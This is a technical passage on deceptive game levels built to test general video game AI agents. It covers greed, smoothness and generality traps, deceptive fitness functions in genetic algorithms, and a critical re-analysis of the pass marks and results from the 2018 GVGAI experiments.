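The same experiment shows that judging an event by whether it usually comes before a win can be misleading. Green and colleagues compared how often each event happened in winning runs with how often it happened in all runs. A cocoon opening was strongly associated with losing, even though it is necessary for the highest score. Most agents did not use the cocoons to gain points, and in the runs they lost, every cocoon had opened. An agent that learned from these runs which events to avoid would protect every cocoon and get the lower score.

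### Flower

In Flower, the reward grows while the agent waits. The 2018 version has a single seed, worth 0 points at first and up to 10 as a full flower. The agent can pick it at any stage, and it then starts growing again from 0. Play continues until time runs out. The version Bontrager and colleagues describe has several seeds, and a new one begins to grow only after the agent has left the square.

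Flower has no wall, so an agent that picks a flower too early can still change its strategy. It loses only the time it spent picking the flower and the growth the flower would otherwise have kept. Each harvest is a small greed trap, and the total loss depends on how often the agent picks too early.

A simple model shows when waiting pays. As an illustration, suppose a flower is worth kt points after growing for t steps, and each harvest costs a further c steps in which nothing grows, for example while the agent moves off the square. The average number of points per step is then

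kt / (t + c).

The derivative of this with respect to t is kc/(t + c)², which is positive when c > 0, so the agent should wait until the flower stops growing and then pick it at once. With k = 1, c = 2 and a maximum value of 10, picking after one step earns 0.33 points per step, picking after five earns 0.71, and picking after ten earns 0.83. Waiting until step 15 lowers the rate to 0.59, because the flower stops growing at step 10.

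If c is zero, the rate is k however long the agent waits, so ten harvests of one point are as good as one harvest of ten. To set a trap, the designer therefore has to make each harvest take some time or make the flower grow unevenly. The 2018 version seems to use uneven growth, since Anderson and colleagues say an agent can reach the required 30 points only if it lets the flower grow to at least its second stage.

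Growth in stages also makes the trap more effective against planners. Suppose an agent stands next to a flower, doesn't discount future points, and replans after every move. If the flower gains value at every step and harvesting takes time, even a short search shows that waiting a little is better. The agent reaches the same conclusion after each move, so it keeps waiting until the flower is fully grown, although it never looked that far ahead. If the flower gains value only every twenty steps and the agent looks ten steps ahead, the agent will often see no benefit in waiting. Even a slight preference for earlier points will then make it pick the flower immediately. Each stage should therefore last longer than the agent's horizon.

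As in Butterflies, a slow agent may do well by accident. When there are several flowers, each one grows while the agent is busy with the others, so a slower agent finds them more mature. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that some planning agents outscored their learning agent for this reason, rather than because they understood the game. The single-seed version reduces this problem because the agent has no other flowers to visit and can stay beside the one it has.

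## Designing traps for agents that sample or generalise

An agent that looks far enough ahead can still play badly if it samples only a few possible futures, or if it trusts a rule that has always held before. Computer scientists studying evolutionary search analysed misleading samples long before anyone built them into a video game, and their smallest examples are simple enough to check by hand.

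### Deception in evolutionary search

A genetic algorithm looks for good solutions by imitating natural selection. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) describes the simplest form, in which every candidate solution is a string of bits. The algorithm starts with random strings and gives each a score, called its fitness. It copies the fitter strings, discards the weaker ones, and alters the copies by flipping single bits (mutation) or exchanging pieces between two strings (crossover). Then it scores the new strings and repeats the process.

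The usual explanation of why this works relies on patterns called schemas. The schema 1\*\*0, for example, covers all four-bit strings that begin with 1 and end with 0, since an asterisk matches either value. Every string fits many schemas, so its fitness gives a little evidence about each of them. According to the building blocks hypothesis, the algorithm first finds short patterns with high average fitness and then combines them into longer ones. Like a short horizon, this is a shortcut, and it assumes that the parts of the best solution also do well on average in other strings.

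The four-bit trap function makes that assumption false. A string's fitness depends only on how many ones it contains:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of this kind | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Fitness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The best string is 1111. Eight strings have 0 as their first bit. The other three bits contain no ones in one of these strings, a single one in three of them, two ones in three, and three ones in the last. Their average fitness is

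(3 + 3·2 + 3·1 + 0) / 8 = 1.5.

For the eight strings that begin with 1, the average is

(2 + 3·1 + 3·0 + 4) / 8 = 1.125.

The other three positions give the same averages. An algorithm that judges each bit this way will set all four to 0 and choose 0000, the second-best string, which shares no bits with the best one.

Longer patterns are misleading too. Strings that begin with 00 average 2, while those that begin with 11 average 1.25. With three bits fixed, 000 averages 2.5 and 111 averages 2. Whitley (1990), in *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search*, calls a problem fully deceptive when all the shorter patterns lead toward the same wrong answer.

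Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* helped formalise the analysis of deception, extending methods from Bethke's 1980 dissertation. These methods rewrite a fitness function as an overall average plus corrections for single bits, pairs of bits and so on. In the four-bit trap, the overall average is 1.3125, and each 0 adds 0.1875 while each 1 subtracts the same amount. An estimate using only the average and the single-bit corrections therefore gives 0000 a fitness of about 2.06 and 1111 about 0.56, whereas their true values are 3 and 4.

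A designer can't make the best string as valuable as they like. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, give a set of conditions that are sufficient for full deception. If f(k) is the fitness of a string with k ones, the main condition for the four-bit trap is

f(0) + f(1) > f(3) + f(4),

which holds because 5 is greater than 4. If the best string were worth 6, strings beginning with 111 would average 3, more than the 2.5 for 000, and an algorithm that had got as far as testing three bits together would find the right answer. Single bits and pairs would still mislead it until the best string was worth 7. A bigger prize makes this kind of trap weaker, because the prize raises the average of everything near it.

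A single four-bit trap is easy, since random guessing finds the best of its sixteen strings in sixteen tries on average. Joining many traps makes the problem harder. With ten traps joined end to end and their fitness values added, there are about a trillion possible strings. A hill climber, which repeatedly flips whichever single bit raises fitness most, solves a trap only if it starts with at least three ones there. Five of the sixteen four-bit strings do, so its chance of solving all ten traps from a random start is (5/16)¹⁰, or about one in 110,000.

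Deb and colleagues join blocks in the same way, but each of their blocks has two best strings. In the six-bit version these are 000000 and 111111, and the misleading strings are the twenty with three ones and three zeros. As the blocks get longer, the number of misleading strings grows exponentially, but each block still has only two best strings. Adding a second good solution therefore doesn't necessarily make a problem easy.

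### Are only deceptive problems hard?

Das and Whitley (1991) argue for the claim in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. Anderson and colleagues cite Whitley for this claim when they introduce deceptive games. If it were true of games, a suite that covered every form of deception would also cover every source of difficulty, and few games would be hard for an agent that passed it.

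Forrest and Mitchell give a counterexample, a family of functions designed by Reiko Tanese in which each string satisfies some of 32 terms and violates the others. Genetic algorithms did badly on these functions, and simple hill climbing did better. Forrest and Mitchell attribute this mainly to conflict between the terms. Many terms depended on the same bits, so a change that satisfied one usually broke others. Short patterns also gave the algorithm no information, though they did not mislead it. When Forrest and Mitchell spread the terms over strings of 128 bits instead of 32, so that fewer terms shared a bit, the genetic algorithm found the best solution in 17 of 20 runs.

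Some deceptive problems are easy. A genetic algorithm can succeed when the misleading averages differ only slightly, and Forrest and Mitchell point out that missing the best solution may not matter if the second-best is nearly as good. They would rather ask whether an algorithm finds good solutions quickly than whether it finds the single best one. This objection is weaker for a game whose tester has set the rewards so that the second-best solution is clearly worse.

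Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, propose measuring difficulty by how closely fitness tracks distance from the best solution. In the four-bit trap, the correlation between a string's fitness and the number of bits by which it differs from 1111 is about +0.34, so fitness tends to rise with distance from the best string. They report that the measure correctly identifies both deceptive problems that are easy and non-deceptive problems that are difficult. The measure requires knowing the best solution in advance, so it can't be used for many practical problems, but it can be used for a level whose designer planned the best route.

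Forrest and Mitchell note that, strictly speaking, deception is a property of how a problem is represented, not of the problem itself. If an algorithm could flip all four bits in one move, it could get from 0000 to 1111 directly and the four-bit trap would disappear. Likewise, an agent that treated each route through DeceptiCoins as a single action would only have to compare two totals.

The other objection is that the averages used to define deception weight every string equally, whereas a population does so at most in its first, random generation. *Deception Considered Harmful* (Grefenstette, 1992) criticised analyses that ignore this. For example, if a population is half 0000 and half 1111, strings with a 1 in a given position average 4 and those with a 0 average 3, so the averages now favour the right answer. Whether a search falls into the trap depends on which strings it happens to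 try, which varies with the algorithm.

Together, these objections refute the claim that only deceptive problems are hard. Problems can be hard for several reasons, so an agent that passes every deceptive game in a suite can still fail at games where good play requires satisfying many conflicting demands.

### DeceptiZelda and random rollouts

One family of planning agents evolves sequences of game actions instead of strings of bits. Anderson explains that a rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm evolves plans of a fixed length, scores the state each plan leads to, plays the first action of the best plan, and starts again. The approach works best when changing one action changes the result only a little. Bontrager and colleagues remark that an evolutionary algorithm is less likely than random search to find a very good solution surrounded by very bad ones.

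Monte Carlo tree search makes a related assumption when it favors branches that have gone well so far, so it rarely explores a branch with one excellent continuation and many fatal ones. Anderson gives the example of a gap in a Super Mario level. A person sees at once that they can cross it by running and jumping, but most random combinations of those moves end in the gap. An agent that evaluates moves by random sampling may therefore treat the gap as impassable.

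In DeceptiZelda, the agent faces the same problem when it chooses between two exits. The near exit is safe and worth 2 points with its key. The far exit is worth 10, but it lies beyond a corridor of spiders, which the agent can dodge or kill for 2 points each. If the level held at least four spiders, an agent could kill four, leave by the near exit and also score 10, so a tester should record which exit the agent used.

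As an illustration, suppose an avatar that moves at random in the corridor has a 0.8 chance of surviving each step, and the corridor is ten steps long. The chance that a rollout gets through is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. Ignoring points for spiders and counting death as zero, the guarded route is worth an average of about 1.1 points, less than the 2 points for the safe one. These figures are generous to the guarded route, since random moves would seldom take the avatar straight down a corridor.

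The estimate of 1.1 is accurate for a random player. An agent that dodged well enough to have a 99% chance of surviving each step would get through about 90% of the time and average 9 points. The trap works because the agent judges a route by how a random player would do on it, although it would choose its own moves more carefully if it took that route. More rollouts of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1.1 more precise.

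For a designer, the requirement is that

R·pⁿ < r,

where R is the reward at the end of the dangerous route, n is its length in steps, p is the chance that a random player survives a step, and r is the safe reward. With R = 10, r = 2 and p = 0.8, a corridor of seven steps is too short, because the guarded route averages 2.1 points. At eight steps it averages 1.7 and the trap works. The designer also has to make sure that a skilled player can get through reliably, or the safe exit really is the better choice.

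A tree search can escape the trap by growing its tree into the corridor, because it selects moves within the tree by their results and plays randomly only beyond it. If the tree contains a safe path through the first three steps, seven random steps remain and the estimate rises to 2.1 points, just above the value of the safe exit. With six actions there are 216 sequences of three moves, and the agent has to find a safe one while its early results favour searching elsewhere. More time can help by letting the tree grow, even though more rollouts from the entrance to the corridor would not help.

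The trap also depends on the agent averaging its rollouts. In the example, the chance that at least one of twenty rollouts survives is about 90%, so an agent that remembered its best rollout instead of the mean would probably notice the far exit. Evolutionary planners keep their best plans, which may be why agents based on genetic algorithms did better than most others on DeceptiZelda in the 2018 experiments, although no type did well. But a plan that survived once may have been lucky, and it can be fatal if the spiders move differently next time.

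Some improvements to tree search would make the agent more vulnerable to traps. Anderson describes a "Non-Defeat Policy" that ignores any branch where the search has found even one loss, unless every alternative has also produced a loss. The policy improved results in some GVGAI games. In DeceptiZelda it would tend to rule out the corridor after the first fatal rollout, as long as the safe route had produced none.

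An agent may fail DeceptiZelda because it samples badly or because the far exit lies beyond its horizon. Removing the spiders without changing the map distinguishes the two explanations. An agent that still takes the near exit has not found the far one or does not value it enough, while an agent that switches to the far exit was responding to the danger. Avoiding the danger may be reasonable if the agent puts winning ahead of score or is bad at dodging.

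The second level uses the same layout but has only one exit. Coins fill the dangerous part of the map, and the agent has to collect them and come back. If the trip takes ten steps each way, a random player with the same survival chance completes it only about 1% of the time. But the agent earns points as soon as it reaches the coins, so its search can find some of the benefit even if the agent doesn't survive the whole trip. Anderson made this version to see how agents behave when a level offers only one way to win.

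### Invest and the cost of a sacrifice

Anderson distinguishes a second kind of smoothness trap, in which the agent has to do worse before it can do better. In Invest, which Bontrager and colleagues also describe, the agent starts with no points and collects a few coins. It can then invest points by moving onto any of three bankers. The banker takes the points, disappears, and returns after a fixed delay with a larger sum. The agent loses if its score falls below zero. Otherwise it wins when time runs out, after 1,500 time steps, or ticks.

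| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in ticks | Profit per tick | Discount factor above which investing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.067 | 0.983 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 0.133 | 0.987 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0.056 | 0.992 |

Red earns twice as much per tick as Green, but each banker comes and goes independently, so the best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible. If walking took no time and the agent always had enough points, it could complete 50 investments with Green, 25 with Red and 16 with Blue, for a total profit of 380 points.

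An agent has to plan its first investments, because making all three costs 15 points. With three coins it can only afford Green, but after two rounds with Green it has 7 points. It can then invest all 7 with Red, which brings it to 15 points at tick 120 if walking takes no time. If it moved onto Red one round earlier, with 5 points, its score would fall to −2 and it would lose the game.

The figures for Green come from Bontrager and colleagues' paper and Anderson's thesis. The 2018 paper gives the return as 8 points. That would make the profit 5 points in 30 ticks, or 0.167 per tick, and Green would be the best banker instead of the second-best. In the paper, the rewards also arrive at a random time, but Anderson says that limitations of VGDL made random delays and returns impossible. Anyone who wants to compare an agent's score with the best possible one should check the game file.

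An agent that adds up the points within its horizon sees investing only as a loss if it looks less than 30 ticks ahead. At 40 ticks it can see that Green is profitable, but Red still looks like a 7-point loss. Discounting also matters. At γ = 0.99, Green's return is worth 3.7 points at the moment of investing and Red's is worth 8.2, both more than the points invested. Blue's 10 points are worth only 4.0, less than the 5 invested, so an agent with that discount factor is right by its own standard to refuse Blue.

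This makes Invest look like a greed trap, and the 2018 paper classifies it as one, in a subtype with delayed rewards. Anderson's thesis also lists it among the greed traps, but then describes it as a smoothness trap and uses it as the example of the sacrificial smoothness trap, on the grounds that many agents treat any loss of points as something to avoid.

An agent may refuse to invest because it avoids any loss of score or because it doesn't look far enough ahead. A designer could distinguish the two by reducing Green's delay from 30 ticks to 5 while keeping the price and return the same. A short-sighted agent should then start to invest, because the profit is now within its horizon, while an agent that rejects every move that lowers its score would still refuse. Neither explanation involves hiding a good plan among bad ones, which was the original idea of the smoothness trap. Invest does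 have a little of that too, because a random agent with few points can easily step onto a banker that charges more than it has.

### WaferThinMints and rules with exceptions

An agent can save a lot of work by learning what an object does and assuming it will do the same next time. A generality trap exploits this assumption. In WaferThinMints, which is based on a scene in *Monty Python's The Meaning of Life*, each of the first nine mints earns a point and the tenth is fatal. In the later accounts by Bontrager and colleagues and by Anderson, dying also costs 20 points, so an agent that eats the tenth mint finishes with about −11.

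An agent that looks only one move ahead can avoid the tenth mint without ever learning the rule. Before each move, it uses the forward model to simulate the result. For each of the first nine mints, the simulation shows a gain of one point. When the agent has eaten nine and stands next to another, the simulation shows that eating it would lose the game, so the agent chooses a different move. It evaluates each situation afresh, without using its experience of the earlier mints.

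An agent that acts on learned rules is in a worse position. Suppose it has eaten nine mints and all were good. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a run of successes, puts the chance that the next mint is good at (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 91%. If the agent relies on this estimate and doesn't check the simulator, it eats the tenth mint and dies.

An agent that has died from eating mints may still not learn when to stop. Over ten mints the average reward is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1 points, so an agent that learned a single value for all mints would now avoid them and finish with nothing. If the penalty for dying were only 5 points, the average would be +0.4 and the same agent would keep eating. To get the best score, nine points, the agent has to learn that a mint's value depends on how many it has already eaten. Bontrager and colleagues' version shows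 this number as a green bar on the avatar, so even an agent that sees only the screen has the information it needs.

Bontrager and colleagues connect the trap to the philosophical problem of induction, that no number of past cases guarantees the next one. On the mints, a crude agent can beat one that generalises, which lends some support to the claim that sophistication makes agents more vulnerable, but the weakness comes from acting on the rule without checking it. Some planning agents learn rules during play and rely on them more as the game goes on. Bontrager and colleagues write that these agents might be deceived if they do not verify the result with the forward model. One query to the model before eating a mint would be enough to avoid the trap. In 2018, three otherwise capable planners failed on the mints, and Anderson and colleagues inferred from their scores, rather than their code,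 that they were generalising.

The version with a waiter is harder. The waiter wanders around and drops mints at random, sometimes on the agent's square. An agent that has eaten nine can become trapped and be forced to eat a fatal tenth, so the best strategy is to avoid mints at first and eat them near the end. Suppose a full agent has a one in a thousand chance of such an accident on each step. If it fills up with 1,000 steps left, it has a 63% chance of dying. If it waits until 50 steps remain, the risk is about 5%. Looking one move ahead doesn't reveal this difference, so the agent that escapes the generality trap may still fail by eating too soon.

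The waiter is there because, if the mints were in fixed positions, a learning agent could memorise a path that collects exactly nine of them without learning about the limit. The 2018 paper does not list a waiter among the game's objects, and the second level in that paper has an exit, so results on WaferThinMints are comparable only if they come from the same version of the game.

Anderson gives an older example of testers exploiting a general rule. In a competition for programs that play Super Mario, one entrant did exceptionally well by searching for the quickest path to the right-hand side of the screen. This solved the levels in use but not the broader problem the organisers cared about, so they added levels that would trap any agent that only tried to go right. As with the mints, the rule had worked well in every case the agent had met.

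### Are the three categories distinct?

Anderson and colleagues do not apply their own categories consistently. They list Invest under two headings and call DeceptiCoins both a greed trap and a generality trap. The generality label fits level 3 of DeceptiCoins well, because collecting coins there is good only up to a point. They also say that the version of WaferThinMints with an exit mixes two traps. In 2019, Bontrager and colleagues introduced four different categories when they studied learning agents.

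Greed and smoothness traps can produce the same reward estimates. Discounting values a reward R that is n steps away at R·γⁿ, and random rollouts through a dangerous corridor value it at R·pⁿ, where p is the chance of surviving each step. An agent with γ = 0.8 and one whose rollouts have p = 0.8 would both value DeceptiZelda's far exit at 1.1 points and choose the near one. They would behave identically, although the first discounts delayed rewards and the second's rollouts often die in the corridor.

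The agents differ in what change would fix them. The following table separates the shortcuts by that change and lists loss aversion as a separate shortcut.

| Shortcut | Game that exploits it | Change to the agent that should help | Change to the game that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring what lies beyond a fixed number of moves | DeceptiCoins, level 1 | A longer horizon | Bring the larger reward closer |
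| Judging a route by the average of random futures | DeceptiZelda, level 1 | Rollouts that avoid danger, or a deeper tree | Remove the spiders |
| Rejecting any move that lowers the score | Invest | Judging a plan by its final total | Make investing free |
| Applying a learned rule without checking it | WaferThinMints | A query to the forward model before acting | Make the tenth mint harmless |

The shortcuts are therefore distinct as features of agents, but the categories do not divide games into separate groups. A game can exploit several shortcuts, and two agents can fail the same level for different reasons. "Greed trap" is best understood as a description of how a particular kind of agent interacts with a particular level. On that reading, Invest cannot be classed as a greed trap or a smoothness trap until someone has changed the delay or the price and seen which change makes the agent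 invest.

Other shortcuts would need their own traps, and Anderson and colleagues describe their list as incomplete. They suggest that an agent with a built-in reward for curiosity could be vulnerable to a game that punishes exploration. They also cite the Sussman anomaly, a planning problem. Early programs that split a goal into parts and tried to achieve them one at a time failed on this problem, because they had to undo whichever part they achieved first to achieve the other. A longer horizon or more samples would not have helped those programs, because they treated the parts of a goal as independent.

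## Setting the pass mark and testing planning agents

A run of a deceptive game ends with a score and a win or a loss, and the tester has to decide whether that result counts as a pass. Anderson and colleagues set a separate pass mark for each of the 11 levels in their 2018 suite, and they use the term "the rational path" for play that meets it. They then ran planning agents others had written for the GVGAI competition and counted how often each one passed.

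### The 2018 pass marks

| Level | What the agent must do to pass |
|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Take the right-hand path |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | Win with at least 5 points |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | Win with at least 10 points |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | Win with at least 10 points |
| DeceptiZelda 2 | Complete the dangerous route and return to the exit |
| SisterSaviour | Reach 20 points |
| Butterflies | Win with more than 30 points |
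| Flower | Score at least 30 points |
| Invest | Invest any amount without losing the game |
| WaferThinMints 1 | Score 9 points and survive until time runs out |
| WaferThinMints 2 | Score 9 points and leave by the exit |

The pass marks vary a lot in difficulty. The mark on the mints is nine points, the best possible score, so an agent has to play perfectly to pass. On Invest, an agent can pass by stepping onto a banker once.

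The pass mark of 20 for SisterSaviour doesn't fit the published rules. An agent gets 3 points for rescuing three hostages, and in the 2018 paper the scorpion is worth 14, so the route the paper describes yields only 17. Yet the results include 14 passes. Anderson later gave the scorpion's value as 17, which brings the total to 20, so the 2018 figure is probably a mistake. However, *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019) also gives 14. A tester who repeats the experiment should check the game file, or ignore the score and require a win, which is possible only for an agent that avoided the trap.

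Whether an agent passes Invest depends almost entirely on the pass mark. In the 2018 experiments, Return42, aStar and YBCriber all passed every run. When Bontrager and colleagues ran the same three agents about 150 times each, Return42 averaged 190.1 points, aStar 17.5 and YBCriber 10.9. Judged on these averages, YBCriber would fail with a mark of 15, and only Return42 would pass with a mark of 100. Even Return42 earned only about half of what an ideal investor could make. The 2018 mark shows whether an agent will ever accept a loss of points, but gives little evidence of whether it can plan a series of investments.

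Flower has a similar problem. An agent can reach 30 by repeatedly picking the flower at its second stage, even though Anderson and colleagues describe waiting for the full flower as the rational solution. The mark also doesn't carry over to other levels. YBCriber never reached 30 on the 2018 level but averaged about 300 in both Bontrager and colleagues' experiments and Anderson's later ones.

In Butterflies, a quick win usually earns 20 to 30 points, and the pass mark is just above that range. Each butterfly is worth 2 points, so an agent needs 16 to pass. If it could have caught 15 by catching every butterfly immediately, it needs only one more. An agent that plays well can get 50 to 60 points, so reaching a mark of 45 would be better evidence of patience. But the higher mark would also fail some patient agents that were unlucky, since the butterflies move at random.

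One way to set the pass mark is to require more than the most an agent can score after taking the bait. In SisterSaviour, an agent that kills all three hostages gets 6 points, so any score above 6 would pass. In Invest, a passing score would have to exceed the number of coins an agent can collect without investing. Anderson's thesis uses a threshold of this kind, treating an average above 5 as a sign that the agent escaped the trap at least once. A mark chosen this way tests whether the agent took the bait, while a mark close to the best possible score also tests how well it played afterward. Publishing the scores would let readers apply either mark. The 2018 paper gives only the number of passes, so readers can't tell how many agents would have passed Butterflies with a mark of 45.

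### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Anderson and colleagues ran 36 agents 10 times on each of the 11 levels. They chose agents based on how distinctive their algorithms were and how well the agents had ranked in past competitions. All the runs used the same desktop computer. If an agent was disqualified, the researchers reran it until they had 10 results, so the results don't penalise an agent for often exceeding the time limit.

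The second experiment covered 25 of the agents, sorted by main algorithm. According to Anderson's thesis, the results cover 20 runs per level.

| Level | First experiment, passes out of 360 | Second experiment, passes out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 116 (32%) | 192 (38%) |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 79 (22%) | 95 (19%) |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 138 (38%) | 206 (41%) |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | 4 (1%) | 10 (2%) |
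| DeceptiZelda 2 | 13 (4%) | 14 (3%) |
| SisterSaviour | 14 (4%) | 32 (6%) |
| Butterflies | 158 (44%) | 202 (40%) |
| Flower | 133 (37%) | 194 (39%) |
| Invest | 124 (34%) | 140 (28%) |
| WaferThinMints 1 | 235 (65%) | 337 (67%) |
| WaferThinMints 2 | 48 (13%) | 83 (17%) |

In the first experiment, the agents passed 1,062 of 3,960 runs in total, or about 27%. No agent passed on all 11 levels, and none came close to playing DeceptiZelda or SisterSaviour reliably.

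The clearest evidence that a trap caused agents to fail comes from the two mints levels, which the researchers built as a comparison. They differ mainly in that the second level has an exit. Of the 21 agents that passed the first level in all ten runs, 15 never passed the second. Those 15 had shown that they could eat nine mints and stop, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain their failure. Anderson and colleagues think they left early because they preferred to win immediately. If so, that was still a mistake, because they could have eaten nine mints first and still won.

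The apparent advantage of genetic algorithms on DeceptiZelda is much less convincing. Across both levels, the five genetic agents passed 11 of 200 runs. Six portfolio agents, which contain several algorithms and choose one to suit the game, passed 10 of 240, and three agents based on Monte Carlo tree search passed 3 of 120. Two of the genetic agents achieved all 11 of the genetic passes, and one portfolio agent, bladerunner, achieved 9 of the 10 portfolio passes. The differences between groups could easily come from individual programs, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms.

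### How to count the passes

The 2018 paper ranks agents by a column headed "Rational", which gives the number of levels an agent passed at least once, so passing a level in one of ten runs counts as much as passing it in all ten. If two agents tie, the one that passed more levels in all ten runs ranks higher. Ranking the agents by their total number of passes changes the order considerably.

| Agent | Levels passed at least once | Total passes out of 110 | Place in the paper | Place by total passes |
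|---|---|---|---|---|
| IceLab | 8 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Return42 | 8 | 51 | 2 | 4 |
| MH2015 | 8 | 31 | 3 | 19 |
| YoloBot | 7 | 55 | 4 | 2 (tied) |
| number27 | 7 | 33 | 7 | 14 (tied) |
| YBCriber | 6 | 55 | 8 | 2 (tied) |
| adrienctx | 6 | 38 | 9 | 9 (tied) |
| maastCTS2 | 6 | 21 | 15 | 22 (tied) |

MH2015 passed the first mints level every time and seven other levels between one and five times each. YBCriber passed five levels every time and one other level half the time. The paper ranks MH2015 five places higher, although YBCriber passed a far larger share of its runs.

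Counting levels passed at least once also rewards luck, especially when agents get more runs. An agent with a 5% chance of passing a level has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten runs and a 64% chance in twenty. SJA86 passed six levels in the first experiment and ranked sixteenth. In the second, it passed eight levels and ranked fourth, though it passed only 57 of its 220 runs.

Anderson and colleagues take the new ranking as support for the claim that sophisticated agents are more vulnerable to deception. They point out that YoloBot, Return42, maastCTS2, YBCriber, adrienctx and number27 usually finish near the top of the official competition, while IceLab and MH2015 had never finished higher than tenth. But by total passes, YoloBot, YBCriber and Return42 fill three of the top four places. In the second experiment, the same three agents and IceLab lead with between 105 and 113 passes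 out of 220. IceLab also uses a portfolio, so it isn't a simple agent.

Depth-first search, which follows one line of play as far as it can before trying another, passed no runs in the first experiment. Iterative deepening, which repeats that search with a gradually increasing depth limit, passed 3 of 110 runs. Sophisticated agents have their own weaknesses, but overall they fell for fewer of these traps than the simplest agents did. Anderson's thesis suggests that portfolio agents may be inherently robust to deception, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the 2018 paper.

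### Passing for the wrong reason

Greedy Search passed the first level of DeceptiCoins, which was designed to catch greedy agents, in all 10 runs of the first experiment and in every run of the second. Adrienctx, a much stronger player in competition, never took the right-hand path. Of the other ten levels, Greedy Search passed only Butterflies.

Bontrager and colleagues' results suggest that Greedy Search doesn't plan far ahead. It averaged 5.0 points on their smallest DeceptiCoins level, 3.0 on the middle one and 1.23 on the largest, where even the short path is worth 2. It may have done well on the smallest level because that level fits within its planning horizon, or because it chooses between equally good moves in a fixed order that happens to favor moving right. A pass on one small map therefore doesn't show that an agent compared the two paths.

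For many agents, ten runs on this level probably provide little more information than one. Nothing on the level moves at random, so an agent that doesn't use random numbers will do almost the same thing each time, apart from small differences in timing. Seven of the 36 agents passed every run and 16 passed none.

Butterflies reverses the usual order of the agents. The 18 agents in the top half of the paper's ranking passed it in 59 of 180 runs, and those in the bottom half in 99 of 180. On the other ten levels combined, the top half passed 37% of runs and the bottom half 14%. The weaker agents were probably slower rather than more patient, and the low pass mark let them pass Butterflies without planning to wait.

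Failures can mislead too. Anderson and colleagues suspect three planners, bladerunner, AtheneAI and SJA86, of generalising about mints. But ten agents never passed the first mints level, and most of the others were basic search methods such as hill climbing, with no obvious reason to learn rules. SJA86 passed once in the first ten runs and 8 times out of 20 in the second set of results, which doesn't fit a fixed belief that every mint is safe. The tester would need to know whether an agent died on the tenth mint or never found the ninth, which a count of passes doesn't show.

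The 2018 experiments also lacked a random agent, so it is hard to tell how many passes needed planning. Anderson's thesis later included one in experiments with 250 runs per game. The random agent won 33.4% of its runs on the eight games that Anderson treats as deceptive. Flower accounts for 12.5 percentage points of this, because agents can't lose that game. The random agent also won 63% of its runs on DeceptiCoins, but had the lowest average score of the 21 agents. It never won on WaferThinMints.

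On Flower, the random agent averaged 332 points, ahead of Return42 with 327, YBCriber with 300 and YoloBot with 254. A good score on Flower therefore doesn't require patience. The levels differ from the one used in the 2018 experiments, so a random agent might not have passed there.

An agent moving at random can also invest by accident. Bontrager and colleagues saw an untrained agent step onto all three bankers and get a fairly high score. SisterSaviour is much harder to pass by luck. Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues ran a random agent on it 150 times without a win, but their basic tree-search and evolutionary agents didn't win either. A tester can't rank planners on a level where nearly all of them do as badly as random play.

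### The results that changed on Invest

Some of the Invest results can't be explained by chance.

| Agent | First experiment, out of 10 | Second experiment, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| IceLab | 10 | 2 |
| bladerunner | 10 | 0 |
| BFS (best-first search) | 10 | 0 |
| novelTS | 4 | 0 |
| SJA86 | 0 | 16 |

If an agent had the same chance of passing in both experiments, the probability of ten passes followed by twenty failures would be at most about one in 200 million. Something about the game, the agents or the scoring must have changed.

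The paper describes the second experiment as an additional ten runs. This fits the results on the other ten levels, where every agent's count is either the same as in the first experiment or higher by at most ten. The 20 runs therefore probably include the original ten. If so, the second experiment is not an independent repetition, and its results agree closely with the first on most levels partly because the two share ten runs.

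Invest can't have worked this way, because earlier passes would not disappear, and SJA86 could not gain 16 passes in ten runs. The researchers may have rerun all of Invest on a changed version of the game. The published rules differ on how much the green banker returns and when. But a rule change would have to explain why IceLab, bladerunner and BFS almost stopped passing and SJA86 began to pass most of its runs, while 16 of the 25 agents kept exactly the same pass rate.

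The discrepancy affects the overall ranking. IceLab leads the first experiment by nine passes. If it had passed Invest once in ten runs, as its later results suggest, its total would have been 55 passes, the same as YoloBot and YBCriber.

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty even when nothing has changed. An agent with a 25% chance of passing a level will fail all ten runs about 6% of the time. On the second level of DeceptiZelda, Catlinux passed four of its first ten runs, which made it look like the best agent on that level, but it failed all of the next ten.

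### What 40 milliseconds allows

GVGAI gives an agent 40 milliseconds to choose each move. *Population Seeding Techniques for Rolling Horizon Evolution in General Video Game Playing* (2017) reports that a baseline agent could make about 900 calls to the forward model in that time, averaged over 100 games. Each call simulates one step.

With six actions, checking every sequence of up to three moves takes

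6 + 6² + 6³ = 258 calls.

The fourth move requires another 1,296 calls, so 900 calls cover only about half of it. Checking every sequence of up to ten moves would take about 73 million calls, or 54 minutes per move at the same speed.

Agents that sample can look further ahead, but only along a few paths. The framework's sample Monte Carlo tree search agent uses rollouts of ten moves, so 900 calls give it about 90 rollouts, or 15 for each possible first action. Ten random moves in a corridor typically take the avatar less than two squares from its starting point, so the rollouts rarely reach many of the coins and exits in the suite.

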